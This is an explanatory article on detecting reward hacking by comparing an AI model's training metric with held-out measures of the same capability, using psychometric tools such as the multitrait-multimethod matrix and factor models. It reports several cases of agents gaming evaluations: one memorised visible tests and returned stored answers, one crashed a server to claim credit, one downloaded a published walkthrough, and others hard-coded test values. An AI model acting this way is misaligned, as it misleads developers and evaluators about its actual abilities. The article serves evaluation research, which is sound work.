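# Detecting reward hacking by comparing measures of the same capability

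## Reward hacking and the use of a second measure

Developers train AI models to raise a score, and they compare scores to choose between versions of a model. A higher score may mean that a model has more of the ability the score is meant to measure, or only that it learned a way to score higher without improving that ability. Researchers call the second case reward hacking. One check is to measure the same ability with a second test that played no part in the training and see whether the two results agree.

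In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents (language models that write, run and correct programs by themselves) build a database from a written specification. The agents could run one set of tests as often as they liked, and each test checked a single feature of the query language, such as joining two tables or grouping rows. One of the resulting programs passed all of these tests but only 35% of a second set, hidden from the agent, in which queries combined the same features. The program had separate code for joining and for grouping, and the grouping code could not find columns that a join had produced. The specification required everything the hidden tests checked.

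### Terms and definitions

Both sets of tests are meant to measure the ability to build a working database. Psychometricians call such an ability a construct, meaning something that a test should measure but nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, separates the construct (which it calls the "phenomenon") from the task and the metric. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. A model can improve on the task and the metric without reasoning any better.

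The training metric is the score that developers train, tune or select a model to raise. In the database example, it was the pass rate on the visible tests, because the agent revised its program against those tests, even though no model's weights changed. A sibling measure is a second test meant to measure the same construct. It is held-out if nobody used it in training, tuning or selection. An exploit is a specific way to raise a score without improving the capability.

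Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking: optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions), $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the two rewards rank in opposite order:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

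Here $J$ is the average total reward a policy earns. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher on the proxy by cleaning the attic (true value 1) than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (true value 2), so the pair is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists.

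In work by Zhao and colleagues, an agent working on a C compiler produced a reversal of this sort. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version recognised each visible test program and returned a stored answer. The search procedure kept this later version, which passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable with respect to each other only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy the same way. An unhackable training metric is therefore close to unattainable. But they add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Whether a given model has hacked its metric is an empirical question, and a second measure is one way to investigate it.

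Their definition requires the true reward to fall. Evaluators mostly use the term more loosely, for raising the training metric by means that do not serve the goal it stands for, even if progress toward that goal is unchanged. (Another definition depends on whether the correlation between proxy and true reward breaks down under optimisation.) The looser sense also does not depend on the model's intent. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators have implemented it. According to the background page from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, the evaluator's intent is what matters for the validity of a measurement.

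Reward hacking is one instance of Goodhart's law, the older and broader idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) applies the law to both benchmark scores and training rewards, and cites Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of its four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional form can occur without any exploit, because the top scorer among many candidates owes its score partly to luck, which does not carry over to the next test.

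### What a score contains

A simple model of a score makes it easier to see what a comparison can deliver. Write $S_{i,t}$ for the score of model $i$ on test $t$:

$$S_{i,t} = (a_t + b_t C_i) + M_{i,t} + E_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

$C_i$ is the model's capability, which is the same on every test. On test $t$, $a_t$ is the score at zero capability and $b_t$ is the number of points added by each unit of capability. $M_{i,t}$ is how much the test's method (its format and scoring) raises or lowers the model's score. $E_{i,t}$ is the contribution of exploits, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is noise from the choice of items and variation between runs. Real scores flatten out near 0 and 100, and a capability may not be a single number, so the formula is more a guide to reasoning than a description of any benchmark.

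The measurement method can account for a large part of a score. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks with a common design, such as the same score format, sometimes ranked models more alike than benchmarks for the same concept did. Gupta and colleagues (2024, cited in *EsoLang-Bench*, 2026) cut accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU by up to 13% by reordering the answer options. The method can also make a score too low. OpenAI notes that tests from open-source projects can be overly strict, because developers wrote them to check one specific change and not every correct solution.

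Now subtract the score on a sibling measure (test 2) from the score on the training metric (test 1):

$$S_{i,1} - S_{i,2} = (a_1 - a_2) + (b_1 - b_2)C_i + (M_{i,1} - M_{i,2}) + (E_{i,1} - E_{i,2}) + (\varepsilon_{i,1} - \varepsilon_{i,2})$$

Subtracting one score from the other cancels out capability only if $a_1 = a_2$ and $b_1 = b_2$, that is, if both tests are on a common scale. Suppose instead that models that use no exploits score $60 + 40C$ on the training metric and $20 + 80C$ on a harder measure of the same capability, with $C$ between 0 and 1. A strong model with $C = 0.9$ scores 96 and 92, a difference of 4 points. A weak model with $C = 0.3$ scores 72 and 44, a difference of 28 points. Subtraction would wrongly suggest that the weak model is reward hacking.

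Zhao and colleagues subtract the raw pass rate on hidden tests from the rate on visible tests, and treat the hidden tests as the true objective. Each task has a reference program that passes both suites, so a perfect score is possible on each, but nothing establishes that lower scores are comparable. They report that weaker models show larger differences, while visible scores stay close to 100% for every model. Because the visible scores barely vary, the difference is roughly 100% minus the hidden score, and some of the pattern may reflect lack of skill rather than reward hacking.

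The remedy is to convert before subtracting. The gap, in the sense that matters for detection, is the score on the training metric minus the score that the sibling measure leads one to expect:

$$G_i = S_{i,1} - \left[a_1 + \tfrac{b_1}{b_2}(S_{i,2} - a_2)\right]$$

For both models in the example this comes to zero. In practice, the constants in the conversion have to be estimated from reference models that one assumes are not hacking. Even a perfect conversion removes only capability. What remains still mixes exploits with method and noise, and an exploit that raises both scores (a shared exploit) partly or wholly cancels out of it.

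*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in which the scale problem hardly arises. Agents fit prediction models to synthetic tables, and the same metric applies to a public test set and a hidden one. In one task, the target is the sum of a signal that the agent can learn from the data, an offset specific to each row's user or device, and noise. The same users appear in the training rows and the public test rows, so an agent can look up their offsets. The lookup fails on the hidden rows because they come from new users.

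On the task scored by accuracy, 69% of the runs that AI judges had cleared of hacking still did at least slightly worse on the hidden data, with a median gap of 0.005, compared with 0.250 for the runs they had marked as hacking. The judges could see the hidden scores, so part of this difference comes from how they sorted the runs. The small gaps in cleared runs are what one would expect if agents kept whichever version had the best public score, so a gap above zero is not enough by itself to suspect hacking.

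### Kinds of sibling measure

Sibling measures differ in how far they stand from the training metric. From nearest to farthest:

1. Hidden tests of the same task. The program stays the same and only the checks change, as with the database. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible check went on to fail hidden ones.

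2. New items of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared GSM8K with GSM1k, a version free of contamination, and found that some models scored up to 8% higher on the original, as *EsoLang-Bench* reports. Lo and Lo (2026) altered the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones.

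3. Another benchmark for the same capability. Other people wrote it, with other items and often another answer format, so its points seldom mean what the training metric's points mean. Desai and colleagues compare how benchmarks rank models instead of comparing scores, which sidesteps the difference in scale.

4. Another way of scoring. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, took code changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and replaced the automatic tests with human judgement. Four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder, and would have turned down about half of those that passed the tests. METR does not read this as a fundamental limit on capability, since the agents had no chance to respond to feedback as a human developer would.

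5. Results in real use. Few tests get this far: Bean and colleagues found complete real-world tasks in fewer than 10% of benchmarks. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues came fairly close with agents that sped up GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. The training metric was the speed of the kernel alone, and the sibling measure was the throughput of a whole training run that used it. In 73.8% of cases the kernel got faster and the run did not. Not all of these need be hacks, because a kernel that takes up little of a run's time can speed up a great deal without moving the total.

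This order, by distance from the training metric, is rough. METR's reviewers changed the scoring but kept the same code, so in one way their measure is closer to the training metric than a new benchmark is. Hidden tests of the same task share most of the training metric's scale and method, so subtracting one score from the other is nearly fair, but an exploit that works on the visible tests has a good chance of working on the hidden ones too. A more distant measure, such as results in real use, shares fewer exploits with the training metric, but a difference between the two has many more innocent explanations.

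### Hacking, contamination and overfitting

Reward hacking is only one possible reason for a training metric to rise more than a second measure of the same capability. In reward hacking, the model gains the extra points through a weakness in the task or its scoring. CAISI found an example on CVE-Bench, where an agent has to attack a server through a particular known flaw, but the grader checks only for the effect, such as a server that no longer responds. GPT-4o got credit without using the flaw by sending the server an endless stream of random data until it stopped responding.

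Contamination is score inflation caused by exposure to a benchmark's items or by tuning to the benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses "benchleaking" for test items entering the training data and "benchmaxxing" for optimising toward a benchmark without its test items, for instance by using similar examples. Its clearest example of benchleaking is ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. Given one problem from the coding benchmark HumanEval, the model answered it and then wrote out the next four problems in the test set with their reference solutions, even reproducing the misspelling "examble". CAISI also describes a form of contamination that doesn't require a leak in training, where an agent finds the answer during the evaluation. GPT-5 did this on a set of hacking challenges by downloading a published walkthrough.

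Ordinary overfitting can happen without a loophole or a leaked answer. Any finite test has some chance features, and a developer who repeatedly evaluates and adjusts a model will end up fitting some of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting, in which information from the benchmark influences development decisions even when no test item reaches the training data.

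Reward hacking and overfitting can be hard to separate. When an agent hard-codes the values that a test checks, CAISI calls it "test overfitting" and classifies it as gaming the grader. The distinction does not affect the score model, because exploits, memorized answers and overfitting to chance patterns all widen the gap by adding points to the training metric that do not carry over to the sibling measure. Prasad and colleagues planted three faults in their tasks: shared users, near-duplicate rows, and labels set by coin flip, on which any score reliably above 50% had to come from fitting the public answers. All three appear the same way, as a public score that is not matched on the hidden data.

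Identifying the cause of a drop in score requires other evidence. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 15.8 points lower on altered tasks, which leaked items, tuning to the benchmark or overfitting could explain about equally well. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* therefore also had the model list the instructions it had received for tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. An automatic judge found that the list included rules that appeared only in the hidden tests on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. This suggests that the model had been exposed to the tests themselves. For exploits, the comparable evidence is the transcript of what the agent did, and CAISI found its cases by searching transcripts.

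Sometimes the gap has a fourth cause, a development metric that left out part of the construct. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passes all of the more than 900 C programs in the standard suite used to develop it. On the hidden tests of *SpecBench* it scored 83.3%, 14.5 points below its score on the visible tests. Nearly all the failures came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, such as ones that call a function with too many arguments, when it should have reported an error. The development suite checked only that valid programs ran correctly. Zhao and colleagues count the 14.5 points as reward hacking, but the compiler used no trick and had no leaked answers.

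## What correlations between measures can show

The conversion behind the gap assumes that the training metric and the sibling measure track the same construct. Psychometricians usually check that assumption with correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely standings on one test follow standings on another. It equals the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. If two mathematics tests put fifty models in nearly the same order, with similar spacing, the correlation is close to 1. That could be because both tests measure mathematical reasoning, but it could also be because they share an answer format, strong models do well on everything, or one exploit works on both.

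### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske gave psychologists a way to tell some of these explanations apart. They treat every test as a "trait-method unit", a trait (roughly, a construct) combined with a procedure for measuring it. Scores can vary because of the trait or the method, and a single correlation between two tests cannot show which. Campbell and Fiske therefore ask researchers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and to put all the correlations in a matrix.

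The invented figures below are an example using mathematics and reading comprehension. Each capability has two tests, one with multiple-choice questions and one with written answers that a language model grades.

| | Maths, multiple choice | Reading, multiple choice | Maths, written | Reading, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, multiple choice | (0.85) | | | |
| Reading, multiple choice | 0.55 | (0.85) | | |
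| Maths, written | 0.60 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| Reading, written | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 | (0.85) |

The matrix has four kinds of cell:

- The values in brackets (0.85) are reliabilities, the correlation of a test with a repeat of itself.
- The 0.60s pair two tests of the same capability in different formats. Campbell and Fiske call these cells the validity diagonal.
- The 0.55s pair different capabilities in the same format ("heterotrait-monomethod").
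- The 0.30s pair tests that have neither capability nor format in common ("heterotrait-heteromethod").

Convergent validity requires the correlations between tests of the same capability in different formats, here the 0.60s, to be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Discriminant validity depends on how these correlations compare with the rest. Two mathematics tests in different formats should correlate more strongly than a mathematics test and a reading test in different formats (0.60 against 0.30). Campbell and Fiske remark that this seems too obvious to need stating, and that published tests frequently fail it. A harder requirement is that the two mathematics tests should also correlate more strongly than a mathematics test and a reading test in the same format. Here they do, but only by 0.60 to 0.55. A further criterion, which needs at least three capabilities, is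 that the capabilities should relate to each other in the same pattern across formats.

Mathematics and reading scores correlate at 0.55 when the tests share a format and at 0.30 when they don't. Since only the match of format differs, the extra 0.25 is a method effect.

A developer who compares one training metric with one sibling measure has a single cell of this matrix, the 0.60, and no other correlations to compare it with. Campbell and Fiske found that most published studies reported only fragments like this, and thought that this concealed how strong method effects were. In data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. These ratings correlated between 0.63 and 0.78 with each other. A word-association test measured the same traits, but no trait's rating correlated above 0.16 with its test score. The children's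 ratings seem to have captured a general impression of each classmate, and anyone who saw only the ratings would have concluded that courteous children are honest.

Their other classic case is a test that failed because it correlated too highly with a test of something else. Thorndike (1936) compared a test of social intelligence with a test of mental alertness. Three subtests of social intelligence correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with each other, and between 0.29 and 0.40 with mental-alertness subtests of a different type. Taken alone, the correlations among the social-intelligence subtests showed some convergent validity, but the comparison gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

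How different two methods are matters as much as how well they agree. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum, where reliability is agreement between maximally similar methods and validity is agreement between maximally different ones. Hidden tests of the same database program, like those Zhao and colleagues used, lie near the reliability end. If the program does equally well on them, its score is repeatable, but this supports claims about building databases in general less than success in real use would. Discriminant evidence is also never complete, because researchers can show that a mathematics test differs from a reading test and a history test, but not that it differs from everything else a model might be good at.

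### The latent factor model

Statisticians express the same ideas with the latent factor model. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes it as

$$x = Lf + e$$

where $x$ lists one model's scores on $p$ tests, $f$ lists its standing on $k$ unobserved factors (with $k$ smaller than $p$), $L$ is a table of loadings that give the weight of each factor in each test, and $e$ is error specific to each test. Suppose tests $a$ and $b$ should measure construct $c$ and test $d$ should not. Convergent validity then requires that $L_{a,c}$ and $L_{b,c}$ both be positive, and discriminant validity that $L_{d,c}$ be smaller than either.

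Test format can also be a factor. The invented matrix comes from a model in which capability accounts for 60% of each test's variance, format for 25% and error for 15%, and in which mathematical and reading ability correlate at 0.5. Two mathematics tests in different formats share only the capability part, so they correlate at 0.60. A mathematics test and a reading test in the same format share half of the capability part and all of the format part, so they correlate at 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. If their formats differ, they correlate at 0.30. The reliability of 0.85 includes the format part, so a test can be highly repeatable even when a quarter of its variance comes from its format rather than the capability it is meant to measure.

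A factor in this model is whatever makes scores on a group of tests rise and fall together. Researchers name it afterwards by looking at which tests load on it. If all the tests in a group share an exploit, a factor named after a capability can include the effect of that exploit.

### What hacking does to a correlation

Take a population of models whose capability has a standard deviation of 10 points. Two tests measure it on the same scale, each with independent noise of standard deviation 3. The covariance of the scores is the variance of capability, $10^2 = 100$, and each test has variance $100 + 9 = 109$, so

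$$r = \frac{100}{109} \approx 0.92$$

Now let some models exploit the first test, by amounts that vary across models with standard deviation 5 and have no relation to capability. The exploit adds 25 to the variance of that test and nothing to the covariance:

$$r = \frac{100}{\sqrt{134 \times 109}} \approx 0.83$$

If the same exploit raises both tests equally, it adds 25 to the covariance as well:

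$$r = \frac{125}{134} \approx 0.93$$

The correlation is now slightly higher than when nobody cheated. An evaluator who treated agreement as a sign of validity would prefer the two exploitable tests to the two clean ones. The table gives these results and some variations.

| Situation | Correlation |
|---|---|
| No exploit | 0.92 |
| Exploit on one test, unrelated to capability | 0.83 |
| A different, unrelated exploit on each test | 0.75 |
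| One shared exploit, equally strong on both tests | 0.93 |
| Exploit on one test that adds half a point per point of capability | 0.94 |
| The same boost for every model | 0.92 |
| One average model in fifty gains 15 points on one test | 0.90 |
| No exploit, but capability has a standard deviation of only 4 | 0.64 |

An exploit lowers the correlation between two tests only if its effect on scores varies between models independently of their capability. If every developer trains on material that resembles one benchmark and every model gains 8 points, a correlation of 0.92 stays at 0.92, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a correlation. If stronger models are better at finding an exploit that works on only one test, the correlation can rise, because the exploit widens the gaps between stronger and weaker models on that test and makes the noise smaller in comparison.

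A single hacked model barely changes the correlation between two tests. If hacking raises one model's score by 15 points, five times the noise on the test, the correlation among fifty models falls only from 0.92 to about 0.90. With fifty models and a true correlation of 0.92, chance alone would often produce a value anywhere from 0.86 to 0.95. To find the hacked model, an evaluator has to check how far each model's score is from the score predicted from the other test.

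The last row of the table shows the opposite error. When models are close in capability, the same noise makes up more of the differences between them, and the correlation drops to 0.64 without any hacking. Campbell and Fiske warn about samples with a narrow range for this reason, and they consider the problem worse when the range is narrowed more for some traits than for others. A comparison of a few leading models that all score between 90 and 95 has this problem, so a low correlation there is poor evidence of an exploit.

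Examining the full matrix of correlations works better than examining a single one, but only against certain exploits. Suppose that some models have learned to write answers that impress the grading model in any subject, and that this raises the variance of each written test by a quarter. The correlation between written mathematics and written reading rises from 0.55 to 0.64, and the correlation between the two mathematics tests falls from 0.60 to 0.54. An evaluator would see a strong method effect and weak discriminant validity, and have reason to distrust the grading.

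Suppose instead that the exploit affects only mathematics, because some models have seen the answers to both mathematics tests. This adds the same amount of variance to those two tests. Their correlation rises from 0.60 to 0.68, while the correlation between mathematics and reading falls from 0.55 to 0.49 in the same format and from 0.30 to 0.27 across formats. Every comparison that Campbell and Fiske recommend has improved. The correlations cannot be used to distinguish leaked answers from mathematical ability, because the leak raises scores on exactly the tests where mathematical ability should raise them.

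### Agreement among 56 benchmarks

In September 2026 Desai and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI benchmarks on the largest scale so far. Existing benchmarks do not cover every combination of capability and format, because nobody designed them to. Few if any have had the construct validation needed to serve as a standard for others. The researchers therefore compared groups of benchmarks, assigning each of the 56 to a concept based on what its creators said it measured. Seventeen fell under four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and 39 under seven safety concepts, such as bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests. The researchers tested 53 models from 31 families, and each model answered at most 1,000 questions per benchmark.

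The analysis left out eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median model, so the rankings carried little information. On the other four, the rankings reflected how well models followed an output format more than their ability. One of these was bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions. Models were told to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 sampled questions asked for a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the instruction got these questions wrong, and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52. A method effect of that size would have distorted any correlation with bAbI.

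For the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues computed the Spearman (rank) correlation between every pair and averaged the results by concept. Capability benchmarks with the same concept correlated well with each other. The average correlation between safety benchmarks with the same concept was 0.29 lower, and some correlations for refusal, safety detection and bias were near zero or negative. The capability benchmarks therefore had convergent validity of a sort, but almost no discriminant validity. With summarisation excluded, pairs of capability benchmarks with the same concept had the same average correlation, to two decimal places, as pairs with different concepts.

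Averages over whole benchmarks can hide differences between questions, so the researchers repeated the comparison on individual answers. They used the simplest model of item response theory, a branch of psychometrics that predicts single answers. It gives the probability that model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly as

$$P(Y_{mi}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the difficulty of the item. For each pair among the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, they fitted this formula once with a single ability per model for both benchmarks, and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then predicted the 20% of answers they had held back. Their measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure different things,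 separate abilities should predict noticeably better.

Desai and colleagues conclude that the reasoning and knowledge benchmarks do not measure distinguishable concepts. Assuming separate abilities for two benchmarks raised the AUC by 0.011 when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge. The improvement was 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, so these resembled each other slightly less than they resembled knowledge benchmarks. It was 0.002 for two knowledge benchmarks, so these resembled each other slightly more than they resembled reasoning benchmarks.

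The method can find a distinction when there is one. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for turning down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks penalise it for turning down harmless ones. Their rankings correlated at −0.42, and modelling the two as separate abilities improved the AUC by 0.062. Much of that improvement is probably because a single ability cannot represent two scores that move in opposite directions, but the contrast with reasoning and knowledge is still large.

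Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematics problems and checks the gain against a sibling measure, a second reasoning benchmark. If that benchmark mostly reflects overall ability, a real improvement confined to mathematics would barely change its score, and the developer might mistake the resulting gap for reward hacking. Agreement between the two benchmarks can also mislead, because scores on benchmarks described as testing "reasoning" may correlate for reasons that have little to do with reasoning.

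Format was one such reason. With the social bias benchmarks, the researchers could compare scores for different target groups on one benchmark, or for the same group on different benchmarks. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, two tests of gender bias should agree more than a gender score and a race score from one benchmark. Instead, the gender and race scores from one benchmark agreed more, with an average correlation 0.72 higher. The schoolchildren's ratings showed the same pattern.

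They also ran a regression across pairs of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, to predict how strongly a pair correlated from whether the two had the same concept and whether they had the same format. The formats were multiple choice, free response with exact matching, and free response with a language model as judge. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When the researchers classified format only by whether a language model does the scoring, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

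The second pair of numbers is weaker evidence about judges than it appears, because every benchmark with a judge in this subset measures refusal, and only one refusal benchmark, SGBench-mcq, has no judge. Splitting the benchmarks by judge is therefore nearly the same as splitting them into refusal and problem solving. Pairs of reasoning and comprehension benchmarks also raise the format coefficient, because they count as different concepts with the same format, and capability benchmarks all tend to agree. The most informative case is SGBench-mcq, which measures refusal with multiple-choice questions and clusters with other multiple-choice benchmarks instead of the other refusal benchmarks, but it is only one benchmark. Separating the influence of judges from the influence of refusal would require reasoning benchmarks with a judge and more refusal benchmarks without one.

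The findings do not depend on old models. When Desai and colleagues split the models at October 2024, the format coefficient exceeded the concept coefficient by 0.43 among the older models and 0.84 among the newer ones. Replacing the default judge on four benchmarks did not materially change the results either, although a second judge with the same blind spots would also leave them unchanged.

Correlations were more conclusive for individual benchmarks. BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes, and its accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that developers report for new commercial models. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning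 benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Developers who train a model to reason better could therefore report falling bias based on BBQ alone, even if nobody tried to game the test.

Desai and colleagues give two main caveats. First, their comparison of concepts does not account for a single dimension of general ability that may raise scores on nearly every benchmark. If this dimension exists, reasoning and knowledge could be different abilities that look alike only because general ability hides the difference. The researchers suggest subtracting the dominant shared component from each benchmark before comparing, but leave that to later work. Second, benchmark authors often define concepts loosely, so two bias benchmarks may disagree because one is faulty or because they measure different things that both deserve to be called bias. For safety concepts in particular,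 the researchers do not treat weak correlations as a sign that benchmarks are poorly constructed.

### General ability and model size

Kearns tested whether the number of parameters in a model could be a source of that general dimension, using the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that range from evaluating logical expressions to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. For each subtask, Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the logarithm of model size, and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores across subtasks. The average correlation fell to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the correlation between subtasks, but three quarters of it remains among models of comparable size.

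A standard latent factor model of the same scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared. Ilić and Gignac (2024) had found a similar factor and named it "Artificial General Ability" by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence tests. Kearns regards the dominant factor as a stand-in for model size and proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences the factors and the factors influence the scores through an S-shaped curve. In this model, three factors share the variance more evenly, at 41%, 36% and 14%.

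The evidence for the size interpretation is mixed. Size explained 47% of the variation in the dominant factor, and the rest may come from the quantity and quality of training data. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three main factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve, rather than the inclusion of size, appears to have split the dominant factor. Adding size improved the measures of fit that penalise complexity, but the absolute measures were slightly better without it. When predicting results on subtasks that the models had not seen, the structured model had a lower average error than an established alternative (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

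Model size is still worth controlling for when looking for hacking, because some tests depend on it more than others. Size explained 52% of the variation in scores on a subtask about humorous edits to names and 12% on one about chains of people who lie or tell the truth. If an evaluator learned the usual relation between two such tests from large models and applied it to a small one, the small model could show a gap unrelated to exploits.

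Kearns hopes that many benchmarks together can give reliable estimates even if each has problems such as contamination, "simply by the law of large numbers". Averaging reduces errors that are independent across benchmarks, but it doesn't remove the effect of an exploit or format that many of them share. All 19 subtasks in this study were multiple choice, so the remaining 0.48 includes whatever models gain or lose from that format.

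The choice of models also limits what a correlation means. A correlation describes a population, and Kearns doubts that language models form one in the usual statistical sense, because developers may release only the versions that did well in internal tests and the field changes too fast for stable estimates. Many models on public leaderboards are also closely related. Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models to 591 by removing redundant ones, whereas Kearns kept nearly all of them. A thousand variants of one base model provide much less information than a thousand independent models, and they may all have inherited the same contamination.

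Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave two personality questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, to 18 language models. Each model answered 1,250 times under varying instructions and short biographies, and the researchers calculated correlations across these simulated respondents separately for each model. They counted a questionnaire as having discriminant validity if its scales correlated with the other questionnaire's scales for the same traits at least 0.40 more, on average, than with scales for other traits. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions came closer to meeting the researchers' standards. However, both questionnaires ask the model to rate statements about itself, so a habit in how it gives such ratings could raise the agreement between them.

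### What benchmark authors report

Few benchmarks come with evidence of this kind. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, with 29 experts coding the papers on how each defined, sampled and scored what it set out to measure. About 78% of the papers defined the phenomenon, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and even an argument that the tasks were realistic counted. Only 35% compared their results with another benchmark for a similar phenomenon, which is the minimum for convergent validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing scores. The percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately when 46 papers were read a second time (a chance-corrected score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect).

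Even when authors compare benchmarks, the benchmarks may not be independent. Bean and colleagues found that 43% of benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, and 8% took all their tasks from another benchmark. Shared questions make the scores on two benchmarks agree, and a model that has memorised those questions gains on both. Scoring methods are also similar across the field, as 81% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the score. Many comparisons between benchmarks are therefore nearer to the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum than their authors suppose.

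Reusing questions from existing tests can also narrow what a benchmark covers. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from its questions would not predict how well models handle larger numbers, which they struggle with. Two benchmarks that draw on such competitions could correlate almost perfectly even though neither tests arithmetic with larger numbers.

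Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers define the phenomenon precisely, measure its components separately and separately test the skills that a format demands. If a benchmark requires answers in a strict format, for example, developers can allow retries and measure how well models follow the format, so that a formatting failure does not count as a failure of reasoning. For detecting hacking, testing format skills separately also lets developers estimate the method effect directly instead of inferring it from correlations.

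### Three accounts of validity

How much a correlation can show depends on what validity is, and psychologists disagree about that. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of validity and asks which suits language models best.

On the causal account of validity, which Borsboom and colleagues defended in 2004, a test is valid if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this asks too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than just behave in ways that resemble it. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. A defender of the account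 could define a capability as the behaviour itself, but would then have to give up the causal claim, since success on one kind of task does not cause success on another.

In Messick and Kane's inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score, including the consequences of using it. The account leaves aside whether the construct exists. Freiesleben objects that it makes validity very broad and explains little about what the construct is. Kane himself accepts that theoretical constructs need some further foundation.

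Freiesleben prefers the oldest account, which Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines a construct by its place in a "nomological network", a set of expected relations to other constructs and to observable results. A researcher who wants to measure reasoning would first write down this network. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning is a weighted combination of tasks such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, and it should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. The researcher then builds a benchmark for each task, checks whether independent benchmarks for the same task agree, and compares the correlations between capabilities with the expected ones. Borsboom has objected that few psychological terms can be defined this way. Freiesleben replies that networks in psychology have stayed sparse because it is hard to give the same people many tests, whereas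 it is easy to run another benchmark on the same language model.

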